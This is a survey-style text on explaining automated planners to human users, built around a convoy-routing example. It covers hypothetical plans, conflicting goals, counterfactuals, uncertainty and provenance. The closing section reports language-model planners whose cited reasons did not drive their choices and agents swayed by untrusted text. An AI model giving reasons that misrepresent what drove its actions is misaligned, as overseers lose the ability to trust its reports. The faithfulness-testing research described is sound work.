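|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later step that this action makes possible, or a comparison with the action the user expected |
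| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in a plan that uses the other action, or evidence that such a plan is no better |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | Scores for both plans on the measure the user cares about |
| Why can't you do that? | A reason why the action is impossible here, or why no plan exists |
| Why do I need to replan now? | The fact that the plan relied on and that turned out to be false |
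| Why do I not need to replan now? | The reason why the plan still works despite a surprise |

Even "why did you do that?" can be hard to answer, because an action may support a step that comes hours later. Fox and colleagues mention an electricity network in which the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this because demand during the evening peak would be too high for the network to change its configuration.

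The questions about replanning arise while a plan is running. In another example, an underwater vehicle is inspecting a site when it detects, at time 215, that two waypoints on its map are not connected. The software has kept a list of the facts the plan depends on, so it can identify the false one and the step at time 401 that will fail because of it.

Most of the other questions call for a comparison, and people easily confuse three kinds. "Why not another plan?" changes the action and leaves the world as the planner's model describes it. "What if the world were different?" changes the input and lets the planner choose again. "What would have happened?" changes a past action but keeps what is known about the chance events that occurred.

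In the convoy example, suppose the commander took the long road and the river flooded. Before departure, the expected time by the bridge was 64 minutes. Afterwards, the answer to "what if we had taken the bridge?" is 160 minutes, because the flood is now known. A different question is "what would the planner have recommended if the flood probability had been 0.5?" The bridge would then have taken 100 minutes on average, so the planner would have recommended the long road.

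### Restricting the planner's model

A user who asks "why not the other robot?" has rarely worked out the rest of the alternative plan. Krarup and colleagues have the planner complete it in a five-stage process. The user asks a contrastive question, and software turns the foil (the alternative named in the question) into a constraint. Adding the constraint to the planner's model gives a restricted model. The planner solves this model to produce a hypothetical plan, which the user compares with the original.

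Their running example is a warehouse with six shelves, where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets and can't occupy the same place at once. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 time units, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Tom passes shelf 6, where the second pallet is, early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it.

The software adds one effect to the loading action, a marker that records which robot has loaded which pallet at which shelf. It then adds "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6" to the goal. Any plan that reaches the new goal must include this step. The plan must also be valid for the original problem, which a separate program checks.

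The hypothetical plan takes 23.502 time units, about 3.5 more than the original. The interface shows the two plans side by side and colours the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled. The user has to find the cause of the delay by reading the plans. Jerry reaches shelf 5 with the first pallet at time 8, but can't go on to shelf 6 until time 19 because Tom needs that shelf in the meantime.

The user can then ask about the hypothetical plan and add another constraint. In the end, the user may accept the original plan, adopt one of the alternatives or reject them all. The software has no information about which of these the user chose or why the user asked.

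A constraint can also miss the point of the question. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, give an example with two trucks, two drivers and two packages for different towns. The original plan uses both trucks. The user would like to keep one in reserve, and so asks why the first package isn't on the truck that already holds the second. They compare several ways of putting this action into a plan:

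- If the planner starts again from the beginning and only has to include the action, it swaps the packages between the trucks. The new plan contains the requested action but still uses both trucks.
- If the planner keeps everything before the action and replans what follows, one truck delivers both packages. But when the second driver starts far away, the plan still has both trucks wait for that driver, who is no longer needed, and it takes 186 time units.
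- If the planner replans the parts before and after the action separately, one truck and one driver finish in 104 time units.

Even the last method can lose the context of the question, and Borgo and colleagues leave open how to identify which parts of the context matter. Fox and colleagues point out that the planner may also perform the user's action, immediately undo it and carry on with the original plan. Forbidding a return to the earlier state prevents this, but the planner may still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. Fox and colleagues suggest comparing the costs of the two routes to the point where it rejoins.

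A hypothetical plan shows the consequences of the alternative a user asks about, which may not give the reason the user wanted. In an example with two planetary rovers, Fox and colleagues ask why Rover 0 takes a rock sample. Without that action, the plan takes about 63 time units instead of 53, and Rover 1 does all the work. A user might then ask why Rover 1 does everything. If Rover 0 is required to do something, the planner adds a pointless trip. If Rover 0 must achieve one of the goals without taking the sample, the planner finds no plan.

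The real reason is that Rover 0 can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the camera needed for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only task it can do. Fox and colleagues worked this out themselves from the details of the problem. The sequence of hypothetical plans narrows the search for the reason but doesn't contain it.

### What the answers cost and when they fail

Answering a question requires running the planner again, so Krarup and colleagues measured how much longer restricted problems take to solve. They used four problems from each of three planning competition domains, which involve scheduling a space station crew, stacking crates and operating lifts. For each problem, they generated ten random questions of each of the seven types found in their puzzle study, which gave 840 restricted problems.

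The median added planning time was below 4 seconds for every original problem. The worst case added 117.4 seconds to a problem that had taken 245 seconds. In the best case, a restriction on the same problem saved almost all of that time, presumably because it steered the search away from a dead end.

These figures cover only the time to the first plan found, which may be a poor one. They also exclude 86 of the 840 problems, about 10%, for which the planner found no plan within its three-minute limit (six minutes for the slowest problem). The failure rate was highest, at 30 out of 120, for questions about why an action is in the plan, where the planner must find a plan without that action.

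Participants in the puzzle study asked this type of question more than any other. Weighting each type's failure rate by how often participants asked it raises the overall rate to about 14%. This estimate is rough because the puzzles and competition problems are very different, but it suggests that testing with random questions makes the method look somewhat more dependable than it would be in use.

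After a failure, the user sees only a message that there is no plan and that "compilation of the question failed". The action may be essential, or the planner may have needed more time. Krarup and colleagues leave the interpretation to the user, though a commander would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases.

Other methods test whether a plan exists. Fox and colleagues suggest model checking, which examines all the states a system can reach. An analyst gives the model checker the claim that the system never reaches the goal. If the claim is false, the counterexample is a plan, and if it is true, no plan exists. For hybrid systems, Sarwar uses a bounded version, which can rule out plans only within the chosen bounds. But as Fox and colleagues say, proving that no plan exists does not yet explain why.

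Krarup and colleagues also tested whether a conversation could continue. They added up to twelve random constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems and gave the planner five minutes for each step. It could still solve 20 of the problems with all twelve constraints, and 27 with at least six. The test left out questions of the form "why A rather than B in this state?" because they fix the earlier part of the plan, which makes the remaining problem smaller.

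On the harder problems, many of the random foils led to better plans than the original. One shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171. This can happen because planners for large problems usually stop at a good plan without proving it is the best. In these cases, the answer to "why A rather than B?" is that B is better and the planner did not find it. A decision-maker who treats every explanation as a defence of the plan could overlook this.

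The method also requires the user and the planner to share a goal and a vocabulary, including the names of actions and objects. They may disagree about how long an action takes or what it achieves, but the user can't ask about an action missing from the planner's model, such as sending half the convoy each way.

### The commander's question about the long road

When the commander asks "why not the long road?", the constraint forbids the bridge. The hypothetical plan takes 90 minutes, 26 more than the expected time by the bridge. By the planner's measure, this is a complete answer and favours the bridge.

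The comparison accounts for the deadline only if someone scores both plans on a second measure, as in the question about which plan is safer. The more useful answer is then that the long road takes 26 minutes longer on average but cuts the chance of arriving too late from 20% to zero.

The commander can also restrict the result instead of the route. If the chance of missing the deadline may be at most 5%, the planner switches from the bridge to the long road, which adds 26 minutes. A limit of 25% would leave the recommendation unchanged, because the planner switches only when the limit is below 20%. The commander therefore only needs to decide whether a 20% chance of failure is tolerable, without choosing an exact limit.

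The software by Krarup and colleagues could not impose this limit because it works with PDDL2.1, a standard language for describing planning problems that covers time and numerical quantities but not probabilities. Limiting the chance of failure requires a planner that calculates with probabilities. Anyone can do this calculation by hand for two routes, but with thousands of possible plans it may be much harder than the problem the planner originally solved. Fox and colleagues mention questions about planning under uncertainty but don't propose answers.

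### Which wishes conflict

A hypothetical plan shows the trade-offs of one alternative, but someone with several competing wishes may want to know the trade-offs of *every* alternative. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes explanations of this kind. The answer to "why does the plan not satisfy p?" is "because then we would have to give up q", which means that no possible plan has both properties.

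One example is a parent planning an afternoon, with 13 desirable properties of the plan, such as finishing the shopping or getting a child to soccer training. If the parent asks why shopping can't come before sports, the answer is that the child would then miss the music lesson. Some conflicts involve more than two wishes. The parent may be unable to take a friend to the sports centre, a child to the music school and grandma to the supermarket, even though any two of these trips are possible.

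Eifler and colleagues call such a group a minimal unsolvable goal subset. No plan within the cost limit can satisfy the whole group, but if any one property is dropped, some plan can satisfy the rest. Software finds all these groups in advance. When a user asks about a missing property, the software looks up the groups that contain it and reports which of the current plan's properties would have to be dropped.

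Sometimes there is no conflict, and the answer is that the plan could also have the missing property. The system's planner only has to satisfy the wishes that the user has marked as required, so it may leave out others unnecessarily. A user who assumed that every omission was a trade-off would give up wishes that the plan could have met.

For the convoy, two useful properties might be "certain to arrive within 100 minutes" and "expected time below 70 minutes". Only the long road has the first property, and only the bridge has the second. If the commander asks why the plan does not guarantee arrival before the deadline, the answer is that a guarantee would require giving up an expected time below 70 minutes.

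This answer holds for all plans, so it does not depend on whether the planner found a good alternative. But someone has to choose the properties beforehand, and users get no answer about a property that isn't on the list. The computation can also grow quickly, since 13 properties have 8,192 possible combinations, although Eifler and colleagues report that existing algorithms can find the conflicts reasonably efficiently. Like a hypothetical plan, a conflict shows what the user would lose but not necessarily why.

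### Correcting the user's picture of the problem

A plan can also look wrong because the user is mistaken about the problem. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and others proposed in 2017, compares the planner's model with the user's and explains the differences that matter for the plan.

Suppose the commander believes that the long road takes 60 minutes, because it did before the roadworks. The bridge takes 64 minutes on average, so the recommendation to take it looks like a mistake. The explanation is that the long road now takes 90 minutes. Once the commander knows this, the bridge has the shorter expected time by the commander's own estimates too. If the commander also thinks that crossing a flooded bridge takes 150 minutes, when the planner's figure is 160, the explanation can leave that out, because the bridge is faster on average with either number.

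Sarwar applies this approach to problems that have no solution, though the user believes one should exist. The method follows possible paths through the discrete steps of the problem and uses linear programming to look for an irreducible infeasible set. This is a group of constraints that can't all hold together, but could if any one were removed. For example, a convoy can't leave at noon, take the 90-minute road and arrive by one o'clock, but it could meet any two of these conditions. Telling the user about this conflict is more helpful than reporting only that no plan exists.

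Model reconciliation requires the software to know what the user believes. Krarup and colleagues avoid it partly because they assume that the user's model is unknown. They also don't assume that the planner's model is correct. If the commander knows about a weight limit on the bridge that is missing from the planner's data, the planner's model needs correcting. A system that always treated its own model as correct would wrongly try to change the commander's belief.

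Borgo and colleagues raise a different objection, that in a complex problem the user may have an accurate model and still be surprised by the plan, because nobody can work through all the possible sequences of actions. In that case, there is no difference between the user's model and the planner's to reconcile. The user needs to see the consequences of an alternative, which a hypothetical plan shows.

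### Changing the problem

The simplest way to answer "what if the world were different?" is to change the input and run the planner again. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) does this systematically by building a causal model of the planner's calculation. Roughly, a quantity in the calculation counts as a cause of the chosen action if a different value could have led to a different choice. In the convoy example, the flood probability is a cause because the planner chooses the long road when the probability is 0.5.

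Formal methods use separate models for two kinds of change. Suppose a planner has computed a policy that gives a route for every level of rainfall. If today's rainfall were different, the planner would only need to look up another entry in that policy. But a different probability that heavy rain causes a flood would require computing the whole policy again, and many entries might change. "What if it had rained more?" could mean either, so an explanation has to make clear which one it answers. An analyst can check both answers by rerunning the software, because both depend only on the planner's calculation.

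Users often know which plan they want and need to know what would make it possible. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the smallest change to the problem that would allow a plan with a desired property. They consider changes to the starting situation, the goal and the conditions each action requires.

Their example is a food delivery. The truck is at the depot with the goods, but the driver is at the coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot, so no plan exists. A counterfactual scenario might start the driver at the depot, where they could then take the truck and deliver meat to the butcher's and coffee to the coffee shop. A dispatcher could also use this scenario to decide where the driver should begin the day.

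Gigante and colleagues distinguish between making a property possible and making it unavoidable. An existential scenario allows at least one plan with the property, and a universal scenario ensures that every valid plan has it. For example, if the truck must always return to the depot after the deliveries, the dispatcher can add "truck at the depot" to the goal, so that every valid plan ends there.

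The mathematically smallest change may be absurd. The mathematics allows a scenario in which the truck starts in two places at once, so users have to add rules about what is plausible. Gigante and colleagues also exclude changes to the effects of actions, partly because these could allow, for example, a truck that uses no fuel.

Gigante and colleagues prove that finding a scenario is PSPACE-complete in five of the six cases they study, the same complexity class as classical planning. Problems in this class need memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the time required may grow exponentially. In these cases, explanations are therefore not fundamentally harder to find than plans. Finding them may still be slow in practice, and Gigante and colleagues leave efficient algorithms to future work. For the sixth case, making a property unavoidable by changing the conditions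 for actions, they establish only a higher upper limit on the difficulty.

Another limitation is that these scenarios deal with whether a plan is valid and do not rank valid plans by cost. If the convoy commander asks what would have to change for the long road to be possible, the answer is "nothing", because it already leads to the hospital. The commander wants to know what would make it the *recommended* route.

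An analyst could extend the idea to costs, but would then have to define the smallest change. The planner would switch to the long road if the flood probability rose by about 22 percentage points, or if the long road became a little more than 26 minutes faster. Nothing in the problem determines which of these changes is smaller. Gigante and colleagues avoid this difficulty in the starting situation, where each fact is either true or false, by counting the facts that change.

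### Replaying the past

After a plan fails, people ask whether another decision would have worked. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, answer this for a series of decisions, such as those made over a course of therapy. They look for the sequence that would have led to the best outcome on average, among those that differ from the real one in at most k actions.

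They model the process as a Markov decision process, in which each action has a certain probability of moving the system from its present state to each possible new one. These probabilities are enough for planning ahead, but not for working out what would have happened if a past action had been different. Suppose there are two bridges over the river, one upstream and one downstream. Each floods on 20% of days, and the records show only what happened at the bridge the convoy used. If the convoy took the upstream bridge today and met a flood, the probabilities and records can't establish whether the downstream bridge would have been clear.

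- If the same rain floods both bridges, the downstream bridge would have been flooded too.
- If the floods are independent, it would have been clear with a probability of 80%.
- If the two bridges never flood on the same day, perhaps because water that spills over upstream doesn't reach the lower bridge, it would certainly have been clear.

All three accounts fit the records equally well. To get a single answer, Tsirtsis and colleagues have to assume a causal model of chance, the Gumbel-Max model. For each possible next state, the model adds a random number to the logarithm of the state's probability. The state with the highest total occurs. To replay a decision, the method draws random numbers consistent with what happened, then changes the action while keeping those numbers fixed.

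The model has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the observed outcome would have occurred under a different action too, unless that action made another outcome more likely relative to the observed one. In the bridge example, the downstream bridge would certainly have been flooded, because the two bridges have the same probability of flooding. If the downstream bridge flooded on only 10% of days, the chance under this model would be 50%, compared with 10% if the floods were independent. An investigator could reach any of these conclusions from the same records, depending on the causal model.

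The algorithm works backwards from the last decision. For each state and each number of changes still available, it compares keeping the real action with making the best change. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of changes, because the replay is uncertain. A different second action could lead to any of several states, and the best third action might depend on which state occurs.

The number of distinct answers grows with uncertainty. If every action had only one possible result, the replay would follow a single path and there would be one best set of changes. With more uncertainty, the path branches after each step, and different branches can lead to different recommendations. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated processes with 20 steps and 10 possible actions, which allow 180 ways to change one action and more than 830,000 ways to change exactly three. They found that at high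 uncertainty, the number of distinct explanations rose rapidly with k, the number of changes allowed, and they suggest keeping k low so that a decision-maker can take in the results.

They also applied the method to the records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each patient had 10 to 20 weekly sessions, and the therapist chose a theme for each session. According to the model, changing up to three themes would have improved the outcome only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3% for a fifth of them. When at most four themes could be changed, there were on average fewer than ten distinct explanations per patient, so a therapist could probably look through them.

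For one patient, the estimated improvement was 9.5%. The method repeatedly suggested replacing cognitive restructuring sessions, which work on a patient's thoughts, with behavioural activation, which works on activities, around the time the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial called this sensible because restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe. Her opinion supports the suggestion as general clinical advice, but it can't confirm that this patient would have done better.

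The therapy model assumes that the next level of severity depends only on the present level and the theme of the session. More detailed records could show whether earlier sessions matter as well. Data from more patients would also make the estimated probabilities more reliable.

Two other assumptions can't be checked from records like these. One is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the therapist's choice and the patient's progress. If therapists chose behavioural activation for patients who seemed more motivated, the method could attribute the effect of motivation to the theme. A trial that assigned themes at random would remove this problem.

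The other is the Gumbel-Max model itself, which even a randomised trial could not confirm. An engineer can learn whether two bridges flood together by watching both on the same day, but a patient can have only one version of a given week's session, so no trial can show how the same patient would have responded to the other.

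## Formal methods: showing uncertainty and the information a plan rests on

The hypothetical plans in the previous section take the planner's probabilities and data as given. If the convoy planner estimates a 0.2 chance of a flood, every comparison between the bridge and the long road depends on that estimate. A commander may want to know how much to trust it, where it came from, and whether it is worth finding out more before leaving.

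### How sure is the plan?

The simplest thing a planner can show is the probability that its plan succeeds. For the bridge, this is 80% if success means arriving within 100 minutes, but 100% if any arrival counts, because the convoy arrives eventually even when the bridge floods.

The spread of outcomes shows how bad a failure would be. The bridge takes either 40 or 160 minutes, never the 64 minutes the planner reports. Some planners account for the spread by optimising a risk measure, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes as a way of turning the whole distribution of outcomes into one number. A common choice is the average over the worst cases. Over the worst 40% of cases, the bridge averages 100 minutes, so the long road is better at 90. Over the worst half, the bridge averages 88 minutes and is the better route. The recommendation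 then depends on a cut-off that somebody chose, whereas a commander who sees "40 or 160 minutes" can judge the risk directly.

Neither figure shows how much evidence supports the 0.2. If the river flooded on two of the ten comparable days on record, the best estimate is 0.2, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.5. The planner switches to the long road at 0.417, so some values within the interval would change its recommendation. With ten floods in fifty days, the estimate is still 0.2, but the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.33, and the bridge has the shorter expected time across that whole range. Simulating the trip a million times would not reveal this difference, because every run would use the same 0.2.

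Robust Markov decision processes model this kind of doubt. Suilen, Badings and colleagues explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that an ordinary Markov decision process assumes precisely known probabilities, while a robust one only requires each probability to lie within a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics, interprets this set as all the probabilities that are plausible given the data, and judges a policy by its worst result within the set. If p can be anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the bridge's worst expected time is 100 minutes, so a robust planner picks the long road. With the fifty-day record, the worst expected time is about 80 minutes, so it picks the bridge.

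Instead of planning for the worst case, a planner can average over the unknown probability if it has a prior distribution for it, according to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). If all values between 0.05 and 0.5 are equally likely, their average is 0.275, the bridge takes 73 minutes on average, and the planner recommends it. There is a case for the bridge even without a prior. On average, it takes at most 10 minutes longer than the long road (at p = 0.5), while the long road could take 44 minutes longer than the bridge (at p = 0.05).

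A commander who hears only that the long road is the "robust" plan learns none of this. A sentence such as "the bridge is faster on average if the flood risk is below 42%, and our records put the risk between 5% and 50%" would be more useful. It also shows that the chance of missing the deadline by the bridge could be anything from 5% to 50%, which may be enough for some commanders to decide. Experiments would have to test how people react to such information.

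### Counterfactuals close to a boundary

Counterfactual answers can be uncertain too. One example is "The planner would choose the long road if the flood risk were 42%." The two routes are almost equal at that risk, so a small error in a travel time could make the answer wrong.

*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in classifiers, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. The usual counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would get a refused application approved. That change tends to put the application just past the boundary between the two outcomes, where the model's output is least certain.

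CONFEX avoids such places with conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels. An analyst first runs the classifier on cases with known labels and scores how badly each prediction fits the true label. The analyst then sets a threshold that, say, 98% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold, and it includes the true label at least 98% of the time. CONFEX then searches for the smallest change that leaves only the desired label in the set. An applicant might have to raise their income by more than the minimum needed to change the predicted label, but the prediction would no longer be ambiguous.

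The 98% holds on average for new cases that resemble the known ones. A counterfactual is not such a case, because an algorithm has searched for it and may have found it where there is hardly any data. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore compute the threshold from known cases near each candidate, which gives an approximate local guarantee. An exact guarantee for every possible input requires further assumptions unless the inputs are discrete.

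CONFEX was built for classifiers and would not be easy to adapt to planners. A classifier's known cases come with the correct label, but records of past convoys rarely show which plan would have been best. There may also be millions of possible plans, whereas a loan decision has two outcomes. An analyst can still get part of the benefit by asking how high the flood forecast would have to be for the long road to be the better choice even if the forecast were 0.1 too high. The answer is 0.517, compared with 0.417 when the forecast is taken as exact.

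### Tracing a plan back to its sources

Provenance covers where information came from, such as whether the flood probability was based on ten days of records or fifty. In *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) extended a planner called SHOP3, which breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches actions that someone can carry out. As it plans, the extended version records which earlier actions each step depends on, which parts of the planner's model justify that step, and which sources the planner's information came from.

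Other software turns these records into a graph using PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance on the web. The graph links entities (such as beliefs, maps and sensors), activities (here the planned actions) and agents (the people or machines that perform them). An algorithm then works out the environment, E(m), of each action or belief m. This is a list of sets of basic assumptions, and each set is enough on its own to support m.

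Suppose either a river gauge or a drone photograph is enough for the planner to establish that the bridge is clear. The environment of the belief "the bridge is clear" is then {{gauge}, {drone}}. If the convoy's rules required both sources, it would be {{gauge, drone}}, a list with a single set.

To see what happens without certain sources, the user puts them in a set N and the software computes

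E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}.

It keeps only the sets that share nothing with N. If no set is left, m has lost its support. If either source is enough, deleting the gauge leaves {{drone}}, so the belief is still supported. If the rules require both, no set is left. Because the algorithm computes the environments in advance, users can delete sources on screen and immediately see which parts of the plan fail.

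Friedman and colleagues demonstrate this with a plan to photograph a site and transmit the image, which either a ground rover or an aircraft can do. If the user deletes the terrain map or the aircraft, the goal can still be achieved. But every photograph in the plan depends on the same belief about what is visible from one waypoint. An error in that belief could make both vehicles fail, even though they appear to be backups for each other. A plain list of vehicles and sources would not show this shared dependence.

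The software also passes confidence ratings along the graph. An action that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their ratings, and one that needs only one of several gets the highest. In the demonstration, the terrain map is rated 0.2 and the elevation map 0.8. The rover's part of the plan has a low rating because it depends on the terrain map, but the goal keeps the higher rating of the aircraft's part. Without the aircraft, the plan would still be formally valid, but its rating would be only 0.2.

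This rule is easy to follow, but it can mislead anyone who reads the ratings as probabilities. If an action needs ten independent inputs that are each right 80% of the time, all ten are right only about 11% of the time, but the rule still rates the action 0.8. The rating is too low when there are alternative sources. At least one of two independent sources with 80% reliability is right 96% of the time, but the rule again gives 0.8. Ratings that are too high are more dangerous for planning, since a long plan can keep adding necessary inputs without its rating dropping. Friedman and colleagues mention Bayesian methods as an alternative, though these would need some estimate of how closely the errors of different sources are linked.

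Deleting a source shows whether the plan can still go ahead, not whether the planner would still choose it. The convoy can drive over the bridge without a flood forecast, so a graph of what the bridge plan requires might still show the plan as feasible after the forecast is deleted, even though the low forecast is the whole reason for preferring the bridge. Testing whether the planner would still choose the bridge requires running the planner again with a different forecast.

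Friedman and colleagues took their questions partly from directives for intelligence analysts. The questions concern the reliability, influence and necessity of sources. Of the six questions by Fox and colleagues, the Friedman method answers "why did you do that?" and partly answers those about safety and replanning. It can't answer "why didn't you do something else?" or "why can't you do that?", because the graph covers only the plan that the planner returned. The graph therefore also omits sources that the planner never consulted, so a commander can't use it to check what the planner ignored. Friedman and colleagues say that their display can't intuitively show full plans with hundreds of elements unless software first summarises or filters them.

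### What it is worth to find out more

A commander who knows that a plan depends on a doubtful forecast can sometimes check the forecast before leaving. The value of information is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal V, and R(∅) is the expected payoff of one who has to choose without it.

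Without a check, the convoy's fastest route on average is the bridge, at 64 minutes. If the commander could learn the state of the bridge before leaving, the convoy would take the bridge on the 80% of days when it is clear and the long road on the rest. The expected time would be 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 minutes, so the information would save 14 minutes on average.

If the check takes 10 minutes, the expected time is 60 minutes, still less than 64. The convoy arrives after either 50 minutes or exactly 100, so it never misses the deadline. Neither of the planner's two routes does as well on both counts. The planner couldn't recommend checking because its list of actions didn't include it. Any longer check would make the convoy late whenever the bridge was flooded, although a 12-minute check would still save time on average.

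The value of the check depends on the flood probability:

| Flood probability | Best expected time without a check | Expected time if the check took no time | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46 min (bridge) | 42.5 min | 3.5 min |
| 0.2 | 64 min (bridge) | 50 min | 14 min |
| 0.417 | 90 min (either route) | 60.8 min | 29.2 min |
| 0.5 | 90 min (long road) | 65 min | 25 min |

Information is worth most at the switching point, where the commander is least sure which route to take. At a flood probability of 0.05, a 10-minute check takes more time than it saves on average. A commander who is unsure of the probability therefore can't be sure the check is worthwhile, at least if they only care about average time.

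Real checks can also be wrong. If a scout reports the state of the bridge correctly nine times out of ten, the expected time is 65.4 minutes, including 10 for scouting, which is slightly worse than leaving at once. But the chance of missing the deadline falls from 20% to 2%. The value of information depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. A planner that minimises average time would advise against sending the scout, even though many commanders would send one to reduce the risk of being late.

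Learning more about the odds of a flood is usually worth less than learning the state of the bridge. Suppose the flood probability is either 0.05 or 0.5, with equal chances. Finding out which from old records would lower the expected time from 73 minutes to 68, while looking at the bridge would lower it to under 54.

### What the human knows and the planner does not

The same arithmetic can help in choosing what an explanation should highlight. Guo and colleagues use R(D ∪ V) − R(D) to measure how much a signal V adds to someone's existing decisions D. The result is zero if the decision-maker already uses the signal fully or if the signal has no bearing on the outcome.

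The measure can value the planner's information for the commander and the commander's information for the planner. Suppose the commander has just spoken by radio to someone at the bridge. The planner's flood forecast adds nothing to what the commander knows, while the radio call would be worth 14 minutes to the planner. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that an AI system's output may help a novice but have almost no value for an expert who already has the same information. A more accurate system may not help the expert either, if it improves only on what the expert already knows.

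In an example with chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that each of five image models had information missing from the radiologists' reports, and that the reports had information the models lacked. In another example, which involved spotting faked videos, an AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while unaided people's judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%. They underused some clues that the system used well, including a flickering face.

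They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. Participants had six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six facts, and another, about equally accurate, used only the four that participants could understand. With the six-fact model, the prediction alone reduced participants' errors by 6.0 percentage points, and adding feature scores from SHAP didn't improve on that (5.9). When the display also highlighted the features that gave the model information missing from human guesses, the reduction was 6.9 points. The gain was modest, and because the researchers had created the gap in participants' knowledge, the result doesn't show how often such gaps occur in practice.

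Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that sources can also be useless alone but useful together. For example, one radio message might say "red" or "green", and another might say which colour means "flooded" today. If each message is equally likely to go either way, neither helps the commander alone, but together they show whether there is flooding. If the planner has one message and the commander has the other, each would seem to have nothing to contribute.

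All these studies concern predictions, where the right answer is clear afterwards. Extending the measure to plans requires a payoff for every plan in every circumstance, and the choice of payoff affects whether a forecast is useful. If the convoy planner minimises expected time correctly, its forecast has no further value to a commander with the same aim, who can follow the recommendation. A commander who cares about the deadline still needs the forecast, because the planner recommends the bridge for every flood probability from zero to nearly 42%. Once the payoff is chosen, software can also look for information the decision-maker has not yet used. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to point out such signals in a text.

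### Do language-model planners use the information they cite?

SHOP3's provenance records come from the planning process itself, but a language model can write "I chose the bridge because the gauge shows low water" whether or not the gauge affected its choice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in systems that look up documents before answering. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same failure in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

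The basic test is to remove or alter the source and run the model again. For the convoy, an analyst would change the gauge reading from low to high and leave everything else the same. If the model still recommends the bridge and still cites the gauge, the citation is suspect. The analyst would then change something the explanation did not mention, such as a note that the commander likes the bridge. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out something that influenced it.

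*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this into a score by comparing the actual effect of altering each concept in a question with the effect that the model's explanations imply. *Project Ariadne* (2026) contradicts one step of the model's written reasoning, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the final answer changes. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from a single run. If the model recommends the bridge in only eight runs out of ten with the original reading, one changed answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

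*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example of a system citing a document that does not support its answer. One document says that Mara Lin founded a museum, and another says that she was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers deleted the second document, one system still gave her birthplace as Bellhaven and cited the first. A system trained to check its evidence replied that the birthplace was not given. Across all edits that changed the meaning of the evidence, the trained system responded correctly 69% of the time and the other 64%, a much smaller difference than this example suggests.

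Removing sources one at a time can fail to show that a model depends on one of them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a booking task in which the current request was for two bags and an outdated preference was for four. Given both, the model chose two, so the outdated preference seemed to have no influence. But when the researchers removed the current request, the model chose four, and when they removed the outdated preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern of errors appeared in 2.4% of their comparisons. A similar problem arises when either of two sources is enough to support the same conclusion. Deleting one changes nothing, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model used neither. Testing every combination of sources avoids these problems, but eight sources have 256 combinations.

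Liao and colleagues also ran 450 tasks in which they changed only the label on a piece of information, from trusted to untrusted. When the information conflicted with the correct action, the new label changed what the models did in 5.4% of cases, more often for the better than for the worse. When the information supported the correct action, the label changed what they did in 1.7% of cases. The models' actions therefore depended somewhat on where information came from, but untrusted text still affected them. An explicit rule about which sources to obey reduced the rate of errors caused by untrusted information from 14.9% to 9.5%. These rates are a poor guide to systems in use, because the researchers deliberately mixed good and bad sources and used fairly small models. They also tested only the models' actions, not the reasons the models gave.

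Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared reasons with actions in driving planners that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then output a trajectory. In about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, the scene, reasons and trajectory agreed in 43% of cases for a planner whose training rewarded accurate trajectories. Training that also rewarded agreement raised this to 61%, with another AI model judging agreement. Faithful reasons require agreement, but agreement doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, because a planner could choose a trajectory first and then write reasons to match it.

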